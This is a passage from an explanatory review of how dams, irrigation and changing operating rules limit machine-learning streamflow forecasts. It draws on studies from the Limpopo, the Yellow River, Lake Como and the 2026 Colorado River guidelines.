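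With rainfall as the only input, the median NSE was −0.38, and 41 of the 53 gauges scored below zero, meaning their forecasts were worse than always guessing the mean flow. The best set-up used weather data averaged over each catchment, along with fixed catchment attributes. Its median was 0.11, only slightly better than guessing the mean. Sixteen gauges scored below zero, and the best gauge scored only about 0.48.

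The researchers then tested whether information about a dam would help at a gauge just below the Hartbeespoort Dam. When they added a daily satellite-based estimate of how far the reservoir was below its maximum level, NSE rose from 0.313 to 0.416. This kind of experiment could show how much error comes from a hidden decision, because only the information about the dam changed while the river and the network stayed the same.

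This is weak evidence, however, because the test involved one gauge and the added input was the reservoir's level, not the operator's releases. A reservoir's level also reflects rain upstream. The model without dam data used weather at the gauge, so the level may have helped partly by making up for poor rainfall data. When the researchers switched to weather averaged over the whole catchment, NSE at the same gauge rose to 0.383 without any dam data. This rise was about two-thirds as large as the gain from adding the dam level.

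The low scores across the Limpopo basin have several possible causes besides dams and irrigation. Rain there often falls in local storms that global weather datasets capture poorly, and many of the rivers are dry for long periods. The models also used only 30 days of past weather, far less than in most of the other studies. The experiments don't show how much each factor contributed.

*Streamflow Prediction in Human-Regulated Catchments Using Multiscale Deep Learning Modeling* (Tursun, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared 95 catchments in the United States with 24 in China's Yellow River basin, which has more than 3,000 reservoirs. Median KGE was 0.78 in the American catchments and 0.58 in the Chinese ones. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers trained each model five times and kept the best result. People also controlled the water much more in the Chinese catchments,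 where the median degree of regulation was 0.46, or more than five months of flow, compared with zero in the American ones.

Within the Yellow River basin, forecasts tended to be worse where there was more regulation (a rank correlation of −0.49 with KGE) and more water use (−0.44). But most of the 24 gauges are on the main river and measure much of the same water, so they aren't 24 independent tests. Forecasts were also worse where the catchment was smaller, so regulation and water use may not fully explain the poor forecasts.

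Tursun and colleagues also tested a hybrid model, in which a neural network sets the parameters of a conventional model of a natural watershed. Its median KGE was 0.71 in the American catchments, close to the LSTM's, but only 0.24 in the Yellow River basin. Relying on a model of natural watersheds seems to have been a disadvantage on rivers where people store and withdraw so much of the water, although the hybrid also had trouble with dry conditions.

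### How much of the error comes from people?

To measure how much of the error comes from people's decisions, researchers would have to run the same model on the same rivers with and without a record of those decisions. The Limpopo experiment comes closest, but it covers only one gauge. Tests of the large global models have focused on other problems.

Taccari and colleagues report that AIFL, the European weather centre's global model, had a median NSE of 0.53. Its second round of training, on archived weather forecasts, corrected a problem with the weather data. The dams were the same before and after, so we can't tell from the improvement how much of the remaining error comes from dams and irrigation.

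The choice of gauges may hide some of the human effect. Before training AIFL, Taccari and colleagues removed gauges where more than 90% of consecutive readings were identical. This sensibly screens out broken instruments, but it could also exclude gauges below dams that release the same minimum flow for months at a time.

Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* that Google's global flood model produced forecasts up to five days ahead that were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, same-day estimates from GloFAS, the main public global system. Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026) argue in *When are AI models ready for deployment?* that the scoring was too lenient to show that the model was ready for real warnings.

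The argument is about what counts as a correct flood forecast. Google's researchers calculated the ten-year flood, a flow that a river exceeds once in ten years on average, separately for the model's flows and the observed flows. They counted a forecast as correct if the modelled and observed flows exceeded their respective thresholds within two days of each other. If a river's ten-year flood is 1,000 cubic metres per second and the model's flows are always 30% too low, the model's threshold is 700, so a forecast of 750 counts as predicting a flood. Li and colleagues used the observed threshold for both and required the two floods to fall on the same day.

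The table shows their results for same-day estimates, pooled over all gauges. "Missed" is the share of floods the model failed to predict, and "false alarms" is the share of its predicted floods that did not happen.

| Size of flood | Google's scoring: missed | False alarms | Stricter scoring: missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10-year | 66% | 68% | 94% | 93% |
| 50-year | 79% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
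| 100-year | 86% | 83% | 94% | 99% |

Neither scoring method suits every purpose. Separate thresholds make sense if a warning centre issues alerts relative to the model's own history, because a constant bias then does no harm. Li and colleagues accept that forecasters sometimes use them for this reason, but object to using them to judge how well a model warns of real floods. Their same-day rule is harsh, too. Taccari and colleagues point out that weather data follow universal time while gauges often record local days, so a storm near midnight can end up on the wrong date. But a two-day tolerance is too generous for small rivers where floods pass within hours.

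Even with Google's own scoring, the model missed about two-thirds of ten-year floods, but it did better than GloFAS under both ways of setting the threshold. Figures for the largest floods are less certain because only about 260 of the 5,065 basins had a 100-year flood in their records.

The scoring method affects how visible a dam's influence is. If a dam regularly cuts flood peaks by a third, a model that doesn't account for it will consistently overestimate them. Using separate thresholds for forecast and observed flows cancels out this error, and a two-day tolerance hides a short delay caused by the reservoir. The stricter scoring counts both as failures, but it also counts errors from other sources, such as bad rainfall data. Li and colleagues say future models should represent reservoirs and diversions better, but their recalculation doesn't separate regulated rivers from natural ones.

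Google's researchers gave feedback on a draft of the critique but appear not to have published a reply. Their later paper, *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026), reports that a new version of the model forecasts rivers with training records about as well six days ahead as the old version estimated them on the same day. On rivers without such records, the gain is only one day. The new version's inputs include total reservoir volume and the share of land under irrigation, but these are fixed numbers for each basin, as in AIFL.

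The new evaluation doesn't settle the dispute about floods. In the public reviews of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, several hydrologists objected that the paper relies on NSE and KGE and reports no scores for flood events. Two of them, Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz, also noted that one of the new weather inputs makes the forecasts less variable, which could make the predicted flood peaks too low.

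The matched British rivers give a better idea of how much forecast error comes from human decisions. The LSTM trained on both groups had a median NSE of 0.74 on gauges with reservoirs and 0.72 on gauges without them. On a typical British river, having a reservoir upstream didn't make the forecast worse once the training data included similar rivers. The operators' decisions may still have caused some error, since reservoirs also smooth out sudden peaks, which could offset the harm from unpredictable releases.

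In the United States, the median NSE was 0.64 for basins with large storage and 0.72 for basins without dams. If large reservoirs caused the whole difference, they would add an error equal to about 8% of the variation in flow to the 28% that the model fails to explain on undammed rivers. But the two groups of basins may also differ in climate, and LSTMs do poorly even on nearly natural rivers in the Great Plains. NSE may also exaggerate the difference, because a large reservoir evens out the flow, and the same error in cubic metres lowers NSE more when the flow varies less.

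These medians describe the typical regulated river, where a network trained on enough dammed rivers can learn the usual effect of regulation from weather and fixed attributes. They would hardly change if every forecast were useless for rivers like the one at Vyrnwy, where the whole flow passes through one reservoir and the timing depends on the operator. Ruparell and colleagues conclude that better forecasts for such rivers will probably require data on how people run the reservoir, such as storage levels or demand schedules.

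## Can a model learn the operators' rules from the record?

A model may be able to learn a reservoir operator's decision rule from records of inflow, storage and releases. Many operators start from a rule curve, also called a guide curve, which sets a target water level for each time of year. The target might be low in winter, to leave room for floods, and high in early summer, to save water for irrigation. The operator releases more water when the level is above the curve and less when it is below.

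The curve doesn't specify how quickly operators should return the reservoir to its target level, or what they should do when it is on target and a storm is coming. Researchers at Boise State University who modeled the reservoirs in the Upper Boise Basin hypothesize that the official manual isn't detailed enough to re-create actual operations. If they are right, a model has to learn from what operators did as well as from the manual.

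### How far ahead operators look

An operator who expects heavy snowmelt may release water weeks before it arrives, and a model that knows only the current water level will then get the release wrong. Turner, Xu and Voisin (2020), in *Inferred inflow forecast horizons guiding reservoir release decisions across the United States*, used past releases to estimate how far ahead operators look. They started with more than 900 US dams and kept the 316 that had at least ten years of continuous data. For each dam and each week of the year, their method has four steps:

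1. For every year on record, add the inflow over the next h weeks to the storage at the start of the week. The sum is the available water.
2. Plot the week's release against the available water, with one point per year, and fit a line in two pieces. The line is flat or rises gently up to a breakpoint, then rises more steeply.
3. Repeat for every horizon h from 1 to 30 weeks.
4. Keep the horizon whose line best explains the releases. A longer horizon counts only if it raises R², the share of the variation in releases that the line explains, by more than 0.1 over the horizon one week shorter.

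With 52 weeks and 30 horizons, each dam has 1,560 fitted lines. The chosen horizons, smoothed over the year, form the dam's "horizon curve".

The two-piece line can approximate a rule curve. With a horizon of one week, the available water is the storage plus the current week's inflow, and the breakpoint roughly corresponds to the target level. An operator who makes room for snowmelt every March, whatever the forecast, will show no foresight in this analysis, because each line is fitted to the same week across different years. The operator would show foresight only by releasing more in Marches before a wet spring.

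The table gives an invented example for one week in March over six years. Ten units of water flow in during that week every year, and the example compares only two horizons, one week and four weeks.

| Year | Storage at start | Inflow over four weeks | Available water, one week | Available water, four weeks | Release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 110 | 140 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 110 | 200 | 30 |
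| 3 | 110 | 50 | 120 | 160 | 10 |
| 4 | 110 | 90 | 120 | 200 | 30 |
| 5 | 120 | 40 | 130 | 160 | 10 |
| 6 | 120 | 120 | 130 | 240 | 50 |

With the one-week horizon, years 1 and 2 look identical, but the operator released 10 units in one and 30 in the other, and the best-fitting line has an R² of only 0.10. With the four-week horizon, the line stays at 10 units until 160 units of water are available, then rises by half a unit for each extra unit. It passes through all six points, giving an R² of 1, so the operator seems to look about four weeks ahead.

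Turner and colleagues didn't have the forecasts that the operators saw, so they used the actual inflow instead. Suppose that in year 6 the operator expected 120 units and released 50, but only 40 units came. The operator followed the same rule as before, but the available water in the analysis drops from 240 to 160. The best four-week line now has an R² of 0.16, only 0.06 higher than the one-week line, so the method would find no foresight even though the operator used a forecast every year. Real records are longer than six years, but Turner and colleagues had about 20 points per line in a good case, with perhaps one or two flood or drought years among them.

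They still found some foresight at 283 of the 316 dams. At 256 dams, the evidence met a stricter test, with a horizon of at least two weeks for three weeks in a row and an R² above 0.5. The results often make sense. At Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River, the horizon lengthens at the start of the calendar year, when the first forecasts of spring and summer flow come out. Ice Harbor Dam in Washington, which can store about a day's flow or less, shows no foresight.

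To extend the result to dams without records, the researchers trained a classifier on features such as storage capacity, inflow and elevation. They estimated that operators at 1,553 of the 1,927 large dams in the contiguous United States, or about 80%, use inflow forecasts for at least part of the year. The stated margin of error is 50 dams, but it doesn't account for the choice of thresholds, which the researchers call rather arbitrary. They also describe their sample as well distributed west of the Mississippi, where snowpack makes long forecasts more reliable, but the 1,927 dams include ones in the East.

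A link between releases and later inflow also doesn't necessarily mean that operators used a forecast. Agate Dam gets nearly all its water through a canal from reservoirs upstream. Its operators typically release nothing in January, but they did in 2002 and 2017, when unusually large amounts of water arrived later. They probably knew about the planned transfers. A large release can also cause later inflow, if it empties a reservoir and operators upstream then send water to refill it. The 80% is therefore better read as the share of dams where releases are associated with later inflow, for whatever reason.

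Knowing the horizon made simulated releases more accurate at four large western dams. Errors in daily releases fell by 6% to 18%, but the error in annual peak releases at Glen Canyon rose by 3%. This was an easy test, because the simulation used the actual future inflow, which no forecaster has. The records were also too short to set years aside for a rigorous check.

### One network for many reservoirs

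A dam's records may contain only one severe drought, so a model trained on that dam alone can't learn much about how its operator handles droughts. In *PLSTM-Reg v1.0*, Yu, Chen and Zheng (2026) trained a single network on 256 US reservoirs, each with at least 25 years of daily records. They hoped it would learn from one operator's response to a drought how another might respond.

PLSTM-Reg is an LSTM with an extra memory that tracks the volume of water in the reservoir. Each day the network estimates a release from rainfall, temperature, the date, the inflow and 21 fixed attributes such as the dam's height and main purpose. Physical constraints then adjust the estimate so that the water balance adds up and the reservoir's volume stays between empty and full.

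In one experiment the network also received measured storage and predicted the next day's release. Its median KGE was 0.96 on later years, compared with 0.83 for networks trained on one reservoir each. On reservoirs left out of its training, it scored 0.95. These scores are less impressive than they look, because the network can infer the previous day's release from storage and inflow, and operators often change the release little from one day to the next. A forecast that repeats the previous day's release might also score well, but Yu and colleagues did not compare their network with one.

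Simulating a reservoir for years without any storage measurements is much harder. The researchers tested this on unfamiliar reservoirs, starting each one half full and allowing a year for the simulation to settle. The table compares PLSTM-Reg with the best of three generic rules from large hydrological models.

| Model | Release: median KGE | Release: KGE above 0.5 | Storage: median KGE | Storage: KGE above 0.5 |
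| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PLSTM-Reg | 0.73 | 89.8% | 0.59 | 61.7% |
| Best generic rule | 0.55 | 56.6% | 0.22 | 14.4% |

The generic rules are a weak baseline because they ran with default settings. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describes rules that would have made a tougher comparison, which researchers fitted at 595 well-recorded reservoirs and extended to 1,930 in total (PNNL 2022). Even so, the network got most of the releases roughly right without any records from the reservoirs it was simulating. At some flood-control reservoirs, it correctly simulated operators holding water back during the peak and releasing it afterwards, while the generic rule released more as soon as the inflow rose. Operators evidently have enough in common for a model trained on some reservoirs to predict releases at others.

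Storage is harder to simulate than releases because errors build up. If a model slightly overestimates releases every day, its simulated reservoir will be nearly empty after a year or two. About 38% of the unfamiliar reservoirs had a storage KGE of 0.5 or less. When Yu and colleagues removed the fixed attributes, forecasts up to a week ahead hardly changed, but the median NSE for storage in long simulations of familiar reservoirs fell from 0.69 to 0.21. The network needs information about the type of reservoir when it doesn't receive regular measurements.

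Every experiment also used measured daily inflow, even for the reservoirs that stood in for places with little data. Real reservoirs without release records may well lack inflow records too, since inflow data were missing for more than half of the dams even in the collection by Steyaert and colleagues. A forecaster would then need modelled inflow, and the experiments don't show how much less accurate the forecasts would be. All the reservoirs were in the United States, so the network may also do worse in countries where operators work under different laws.

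Adding knowledge of the rules doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A knowledge-guided LSTM reservoir outflow model and its application to streamflow simulation*, built operating knowledge into the loss function of an LSTM for three reservoirs in southern China. At Xinfengjiang, which stores water from one year to the next, NSE rose only from 0.59 to 0.64. The gain may be even smaller, because on the same data such a rise should reduce the root mean squared error by about 6%, but the reported error fell by about 1%.

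### Records from space

Satellites can supply some of the missing records. They measure a reservoir's surface area or water level, and researchers convert either measurement to a volume using a curve that describes the shape of the valley.

*Satellite observations reveal 13 years of reservoir filling strategies* (Vu, Dang and colleagues, 2022) uses satellite images to work out how the ten largest reservoirs on the Upper Mekong were filled. China has shared little information about how it runs its dams there. A space shuttle mission mapped the terrain in 2000, before nine of the ten reservoirs existed, so the map shows their valleys down to the bottom. Clouds and other problems left only 26% of the satellite images usable, but the researchers raised this to 82% by using clear images to work out the hidden parts of the shoreline.

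They found that operators had filled each of the two largest reservoirs, Xiaowan and Nuozhadu, in about two years by holding back 15% to 23% of the annual inflow. The operators then stored water in the wet season and released it in the dry season. They did the same in the 2019 drought, when the dams were still holding back up to about 46% of the flow in October.

Vu and colleagues estimated each rule curve as the average storage in each calendar month. Individual years varied widely around this average, so it describes a typical year but not how the operator responds to an unusual one. Vu and colleagues also needed the inflow to estimate releases. They had to take it from a hydrological model, so any error in that model carries over into the release estimates.

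The SWOT satellite (Surface Water and Ocean Topography), in orbit since December 2022, measures the height and extent of water at the same time, even through clouds. *Multi-Satellite Tracking of Surface Water Storage Change* (Das and Hossain, 2025) compared SWOT estimates with ground records from 245 reservoirs in five countries. SWOT captured more than 80% of the variation in storage at the median reservoir. Its estimates of absolute volume were worse, mainly because the curves describing the valleys were inaccurate. With curves from ground measurements, the typical error fell almost tenfold. In China, researchers who compared SWOT volumes with reservoir records found that most errors were within 10%, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

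SWOT can also help show where people control the water. Riggs, Dickinson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing operational signatures of reservoirs with the SWOT satellite*, compared natural lakes and reservoirs across North America. Outflow from natural lakes closely followed same-day inflow, with a median correlation of 0.8. At 76% of reservoirs, outflow matched inflow best after a delay.

The median gap between SWOT's measurements of a reservoir is ten days, which is short enough to follow a large reservoir through the seasons but too long to catch decisions like the brief releases at Vyrnwy. Two measurements would show that the level had fallen, but not on which day. Satellite data are most useful for keeping a simulation from drifting. When Yu and colleagues gave PLSTM-Reg monthly satellite estimates of surface area, its median KGE for storage at unfamiliar reservoirs rose from 0.59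 to 0.69, though small hydroelectric reservoirs still did worse than the rest.

### Habit and memory

Even a complete record may be hard to learn from if operators depart from the rule curve for reasons of their own. Gautam and colleagues built a model inspired by Lake Mendocino in California, where droughts alternate with sudden, extreme rain. They simulated operators who strictly follow the rules, operators who rely on past experience, operators who use forecasts, and combinations of the three.

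The simulation came closest to the reservoir's actual storage when the simulated operator followed the rule curve but gave extra weight to severe past events, a tendency psychologists call salience bias. Because drought is the more common extreme at Lake Mendocino, such an operator gradually adapts to drought and leaves the area more exposed to floods. Using forecasts in the operator's decisions may reduce this trade-off. The evidence comes from a model of one reservoir, and other habits might reproduce its storage equally well.

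If real operators behave this way, their decisions depend on events from many years ago. Two reservoirs could have the same level, inflow and forecast today, and one operator could still hold back more water because of a bad drought a decade earlier. A network given less than a year of past weather has no information about that drought, so it would treat the difference between the two operators as noise.

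### Simulated farmers and operators

When there are no records to learn from, researchers can write rules for the decision makers and simulate their decisions. In an agent-based model, each farmer or dam operator is an "agent" that follows its own rule and responds to the water left by the others. Hyun, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Using a coupled agent-based modeling approach*, simulated farmers in New Mexico's San Juan River basin who decide each year whether to irrigate more land. They linked the farmers to a model of the river and its reservoirs, so that the farmers' decisions changed the flow, which influenced their next decisions.

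Each farmer has a degree of belief, b, that expanding is a good idea. Every year the farmer learns the probability F of favourable conditions, such as a wet winter, and updates the belief:

new belief = F × λb / [λb + (1 − λ)(1 − b)] + (1 − F) × (1 − λ)b / [(1 − λ)b + λ(1 − b)]

Here λ is the farmer's trust in new information. At λ = 1 the farmer adopts F as the new belief, and at λ = 0.5 the farmer keeps the old belief. The farmer expands if the new belief is at least the cost of expanding divided by the loss from not expanding.

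Hyun and colleagues adjusted their model to match past changes in irrigated area and streamflow, and it matched them better than simpler rules that ignored attitudes to risk. But they chose the form of the rule in advance and assumed that farmers respond only to whichever factor is most abnormal that year, such as winter precipitation or reservoir level. In *Modeling farmer responses to reservoir operation policies*, Ebrahimi and Shourian (2025) likewise chose rules for their simulated farmers and operators from earlier research. A model with enough adjustable parameters may match the past even if its rules are wrong.

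In an invented example, two farmers both start with a belief of 0.4. One trusts forecasts (λ = 0.8) but expands only if the new belief reaches 0.5. The other ignores forecasts (λ = 0.5) but needs a belief of only 0.35 to expand.

| Probability of a wet winter | Belief of farmer who trusts forecasts | Decision | Belief of farmer who ignores forecasts | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.61 | Expand | 0.40 | Expand |
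| 0.2 | 0.26 | Don't expand | 0.40 | Expand |

If the record contains only years with good forecasts, both descriptions fit it perfectly, but they give opposite predictions for the first year with a bad forecast. Interviews could help tell the farmers apart, but Hyun and colleagues consider surveys and interviews extremely limited in the area and time they can cover. Agent-based models are still useful for exploring how people might respond to an untried policy, for which no record exists. The models' results show what would follow from the assumed rules, which is not enough for an accurate forecast.

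### The same releases for different reasons

A model that copies an operator's past actions may fail when conditions change. Some researchers therefore use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the operator's goals, which they can then use to predict what the operator would do in a new situation. The method searches for the goals that would make the observed actions the best choice.

Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning*, applied this method to Lake Como in Italy, using daily records from 1946 to 2010. The operator has to keep the lake low enough to protect the city of Como from floods but store enough snowmelt for farms downstream. The researchers assumed that the operator weighs three goals and estimated the weights at 0.47 for avoiding floods, 0.34 for meeting demand for water and 0.19 for saving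 water when the lake is low. These weights are consistent with the historical results, which show very good flood control but large water shortages. The researchers also found signs that the operator's priorities changed over the 65 years.

In *Integrating Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Direct Policy Search*, Giuliani and Castelletti (2024) went further with the same lake. They inferred how the operator weighed avoiding floods against supplying water, then calculated the best releases for those priorities. With these releases, the simulated lake behaved much like the real one.

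A model can closely match past decisions and still infer the wrong goals. In the model by Likmeta and colleagues, the operator knows the lake level, the previous day's inflow, the current demand and the last two releases, but has no forecast. If the real operator lowered the lake because heavy rain was forecast, the inferred goals could overstate the operator's fear of floods. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a day when the lake is high and the forecast is dry.

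This is an example of the identification problem, in which different goals can produce the same actions. In the extreme case, an operator who doesn't care about anything has no reason to prefer one release to another, so any record is consistent with indifference. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses which goals remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data.

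Suppose a reservoir operator has released 20 units of water every August for 30 years. The farms downstream needed 20 units each August, and so did the fish. An operator who cares only about the farms and one who cares only about the fish would have left identical records. Then, in a hot summer, the fish need 35 units while the farms still need 20. The first operator will release 20 units and the second 35. A network trained on the 30-year record will predict 20, which is right only if the operator cares only about the farms.

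The ambiguity does no harm as long as all the goals that fit the record lead to the same decision. A forecaster can predict the release in another ordinary August without knowing whom the water is for. The ambiguity matters when conditions change, as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) explains, citing the economist Robert Lucas's similar criticism of economic forecasts. According to the paper, the ambiguity arises because an action can bring an immediate benefit or put the decision maker in a better position later, and the actions alone don't show which one the decision maker wanted. An operator who holds back water in June may value a full lake in June or a full canal in August.

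The paper also proves that the goals can be recovered, up to a constant that doesn't affect decisions, if the same decision maker acts in two sufficiently different environments. For a reservoir, these might be the periods before and after a new dam upstream changed the inflow, provided that the operator's goals stayed the same, but few reservoirs offer such a natural experiment.

Researchers often respond by adding assumptions until only one answer fits, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes. The study of Lake Como did this by limiting the operator to three goals whose weights add up to one. The 2022 paper also mentions combining different kinds of data, so that one source rules out explanations that another leaves open. In the example of the farms and the fish, a copy of the operator's water contracts could settle which explanation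 is right, even though 30 years of releases cannot.

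## What happens when the decision makers change their rules?

A forecaster can predict an operator's releases for years without knowing the reasons behind them, as long as the operator follows the same rule. But the rule may change if a court orders more water for fish, a growing city buys part of a farm district's supply, or a dam's new owner wants to sell power at different hours. Operators sometimes rewrite their rules to use forecasts, as at Lake Mendocino, but many rule changes have nothing to do with forecasts.

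### A change that the inputs don't show

Suppose 100 units of water flow into a reservoir every day. The operator releases 80% to the river and pipes the rest to a city, so a model trained on past flows learns to predict a river flow of 80 units. Then the city grows, and a new agreement raises its share to half. The river now gets 50 units, and the forecast is 30 units too high every day, even though the weather and terrain haven't changed.

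If the inflow varies, the error varies with it.

| Inflow | Forecast (80%) | Flow under the new rule (50%) | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| 100 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 150 | 120 | 75 | 45 |

The forecast was perfect under the old rule, but its NSE falls to −1.52 under the new one. Its correlation with the observed flow is still exactly 1 because the two rise and fall together, so a forecaster who checked only the correlation would think the model was working.

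Machine-learning researchers often call this kind of distribution shift "concept drift". The probability of each kind of weather, P(weather), stays the same, but the probability of each flow given the weather, P(flow | weather), changes. Many monitoring systems only compare a model's recent inputs with its training inputs, so they would not detect this change however long they ran. They might detect it if the inputs included the reservoir's level and the new rule changed that level, but a model that uses only weather and fixed attributes doesn't have that input.

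Comparing forecasts with gauge readings would reveal this change within days, but other changes stay hidden for longer. In *The interplay between reservoir storage and operating rules under evolving conditions*, Garcia, Ridolfi and Di Baldassarre describe two common policies for sharing out scarce water. Under the standard policy, the operator releases as much as people ask for until the water runs out. Under hedging, the operator makes small cuts early to reduce the risk of a severe shortage later.

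Suppose the towns below a dam want 50 units of water a month. With 200 units in the lake, the operator releases 50 under either policy. With 70 units, the operator still releases 50 under the standard policy but perhaps only 40 under hedging. If the operator switches to hedging during a run of wet years, the forecast errors don't grow until the first dry year, when people need the forecast most.

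### Why new rules often come with droughts

Garcia and colleagues studied water systems on the Colorado River, in Melbourne and around Cape Town. They argue that officials need more than information to change a rule. A change takes money and political support, so officials tend to wait until a shortage has everyone's attention. Large reservoirs can prolong the wait by making the shortage harder to notice. In the researchers' simulations, more storage gave people more time before a shortage, but they didn't consistently use that time to adapt. Rules that triggered cuts earlier made adaptation more likely.

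Governments allocated 16.5 million acre-feet of the Colorado River's water a year, based on records from what later proved to be a wet period (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). The long-term average flow is now estimated at about 16.4 million. From 2000 to 2014 the river carried 19% less water than its average for the previous century, and its two main reservoirs fell from 70% full in 2000 to 35% full at the start of 2018. The states agreed on shortage rules in 2007 and a further drought plan in 2019.

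A forecaster may therefore face a new release rule and unusual weather, such as a drought, at the same time. An input monitor would then raise an alarm about the drought, and the forecaster might blame the drought for all of the errors. One way to separate the two effects is to compare forecast errors at gauges above and below the dam, because the drought affects both gauges but the new rule affects only the lower one. If errors grow much more below the dam than above it, the operator's decisions are a likely reason.

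### Lucas's argument

A forecaster who knows the new release rule can correct the forecast just below the dam. Farther downstream, farmers and cities may respond to the new rule too. The economist Robert Lucas made a general argument about such responses in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), which criticised the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. In outline:

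1. People base their decisions partly on what they expect to happen.
2. What they expect depends on the policy in force.
3. A new policy therefore changes their decisions, even if they want the same things as before.
4. A statistical relation estimated under the old policy has the old decisions built into it.
5. The relation can therefore shift when the policy changes, so it isn't a reliable guide to what the new policy will do.

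One of Lucas's examples was the relation between inflation and unemployment. In past data, higher inflation had gone together with lower unemployment, so it seemed that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But if a government deliberately keeps inflation high, workers and firms come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and unemployment doesn't stay low.

The same thing can happen on a river. In this invented example, farmers take water from a canal below a dam, and a gauge measures what remains.

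| Situation | Release from the dam | Farmers take | Flow at the gauge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary year, old rule | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Dry year, old rule | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Every year, new rule | 50 | 10 | 40 |

The farmers have orchards that they must water even in a dry year. A model trained under the old rule, with the dam's releases among its inputs, learns that the flow at the gauge is the release minus 30. It has correctly predicted the flow for past releases of 50. When the new rule makes 50 permanent, the farmers replace most of their orchards with crops that need less water. The model still predicts a flow of 20, but the actual flow is 40 because the farmers now take only 10.

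This model had a complete record of releases, so its data included the decision itself, but not the farmers' response to a permanent cut. Their response to a temporary cut of the same size was no substitute, because they expected that cut to end.

Lucas accepted that models of this kind can forecast well in the short term, but he criticized using them to predict the effects of an untried policy. He argued that the relation can shift, but his argument doesn't establish by how much. The main objection is that if most policy changes are small, people may hardly respond, and the old relation will remain good enough. Glenn Rudebusch (2005) found in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* that, in plausible models of the economy, past changes in US monetary policy were too small to shift the usual statistical relations much.

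Evidence from rivers gives the objection some support. Ouyang and colleagues tested their network on data from the decade after its training years. Some operators must have changed their rules in between, yet the median score was still high, so the changes apparently did limited harm to forecasts for the typical river.

But tests can miss real shifts. Thomas Lubik and Paolo Surico (2010), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, showed that a policy change can alter the size of the random errors in a relation as well as the relation itself, and that common tests often miss the shift if they ignore the change in errors. When they allowed for it, they found a shift in US data. A median over thousands of basins is an even weaker test, because it would hardly move if forecasts failed completely at a hundred dams with new rules. Small rule changes often don't seem to matter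 much for the average river, but this offers little reassurance to someone forecasting a river whose rules have just changed a lot.

Lucas's preferred remedy was to model people's goals and constraints instead of their habits, because goals and constraints may stay the same when a policy changes. Applying this to reservoirs raises the identification problem, since the same releases can serve different goals.

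### New rules on the Colorado River

The rules for the Colorado River are now changing substantially. Glen Canyon Dam holds back Lake Powell and releases water through the Grand Canyon to Lake Mead, which supplies Arizona, California and Nevada. Since 2008 the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams at both lakes, has followed guidelines that the government adopted in 2007. Before those guidelines, the agency had detailed rules for normal and surplus years but none for shortages, according to its *2007 Interim Guidelines*.

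Those guidelines expire at the end of 2026. The seven states that share the river failed to agree on a replacement, and the Department of the Interior issued its own on 21 August 2026, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*. The department's replacement consists of a ten-year framework and a first set of operating rules that covers only 2027 and 2028.

The table compares the starting points for Lake Powell's annual release in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages and Coordinated Operations* (2007) with those in the Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). Releases are in millions of acre-feet. A low Lake Mead means below 1,075 feet in the first row and below 1,025 feet in the next two.

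| Level of Lake Powell | 2007 rule | 2007 rule if Lake Mead is low | 2027–2028 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,600 feet | 8.23 | 7.0 to 9.0 | 8.23, 8.0 or 7.5 |
| 3,550 feet | 7.48 | 8.23 | 8.0, 7.5 or 7.0 |
| 3,530 feet | 7.48 | 8.23 | 6.0 to 7.0 |
| 3,515 feet | 7.0 to 9.5 | 7.0 to 9.5 | 6.0 to 7.0 |

The comparison is approximate because the old rule uses the level the agency projects for 1 January and the new one uses the level for 1 October. Where the new rule lists several releases, the agency starts with the largest one that should keep Lake Powell above 3,510 feet all year. It can later cut any of these releases to 6.0 million, or to 5.0 million after consulting the states. The dam can't generate power when the lake is below 3,490 feet, and water can then leave only through outlets that engineers don't trust for long-term use.

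The rule's purpose has changed along with its numbers. Under the 2007 guidelines, the agency tried to share storage between the two lakes, so a low Lake Mead could raise the release from Lake Powell. Under the new rule, the release depends on Lake Powell alone. A model that learned to predict a larger release when Lake Mead is low would now be predicting an effect that no longer exists. But when Lake Powell is high and inflow is good, both rules can give a release of 8.23 million acre-feet, so the model's errors wouldn't show that the rule had changed.

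After a record-low snowpack in the winter of 2025–2026, Lake Powell and Lake Mead fell to record lows in August, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026). The agency had planned to release 7.48 million acre-feet from Lake Powell in the year to September 2026, when it expected the lake's January level to be about 3,538 feet. In April it announced that it would probably cut the release to 6 million, the lowest in decades, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). A 2024 supplement to the old guidelines already permitted such cuts, so the rule began to change in practice before its replacement existed.

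*Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (Department of the Interior, 2026) gives an expected release from Lake Powell of 6.0 to 7.0 million acre-feet for the year that began on 1 October 2026, with a final figure due in April. A model that had learned to predict 7.48 million at this lake level would be 7% to 25% too high, and the error would accumulate in a simulation that tracks storage. *New Colorado River rules require Lower Basin cutbacks* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Lake Powell was at 21% of capacity in August. At the upper end of the error, the simulation would release an extra 1.48 million acre-feet, removing about a quarter of that water in one year.

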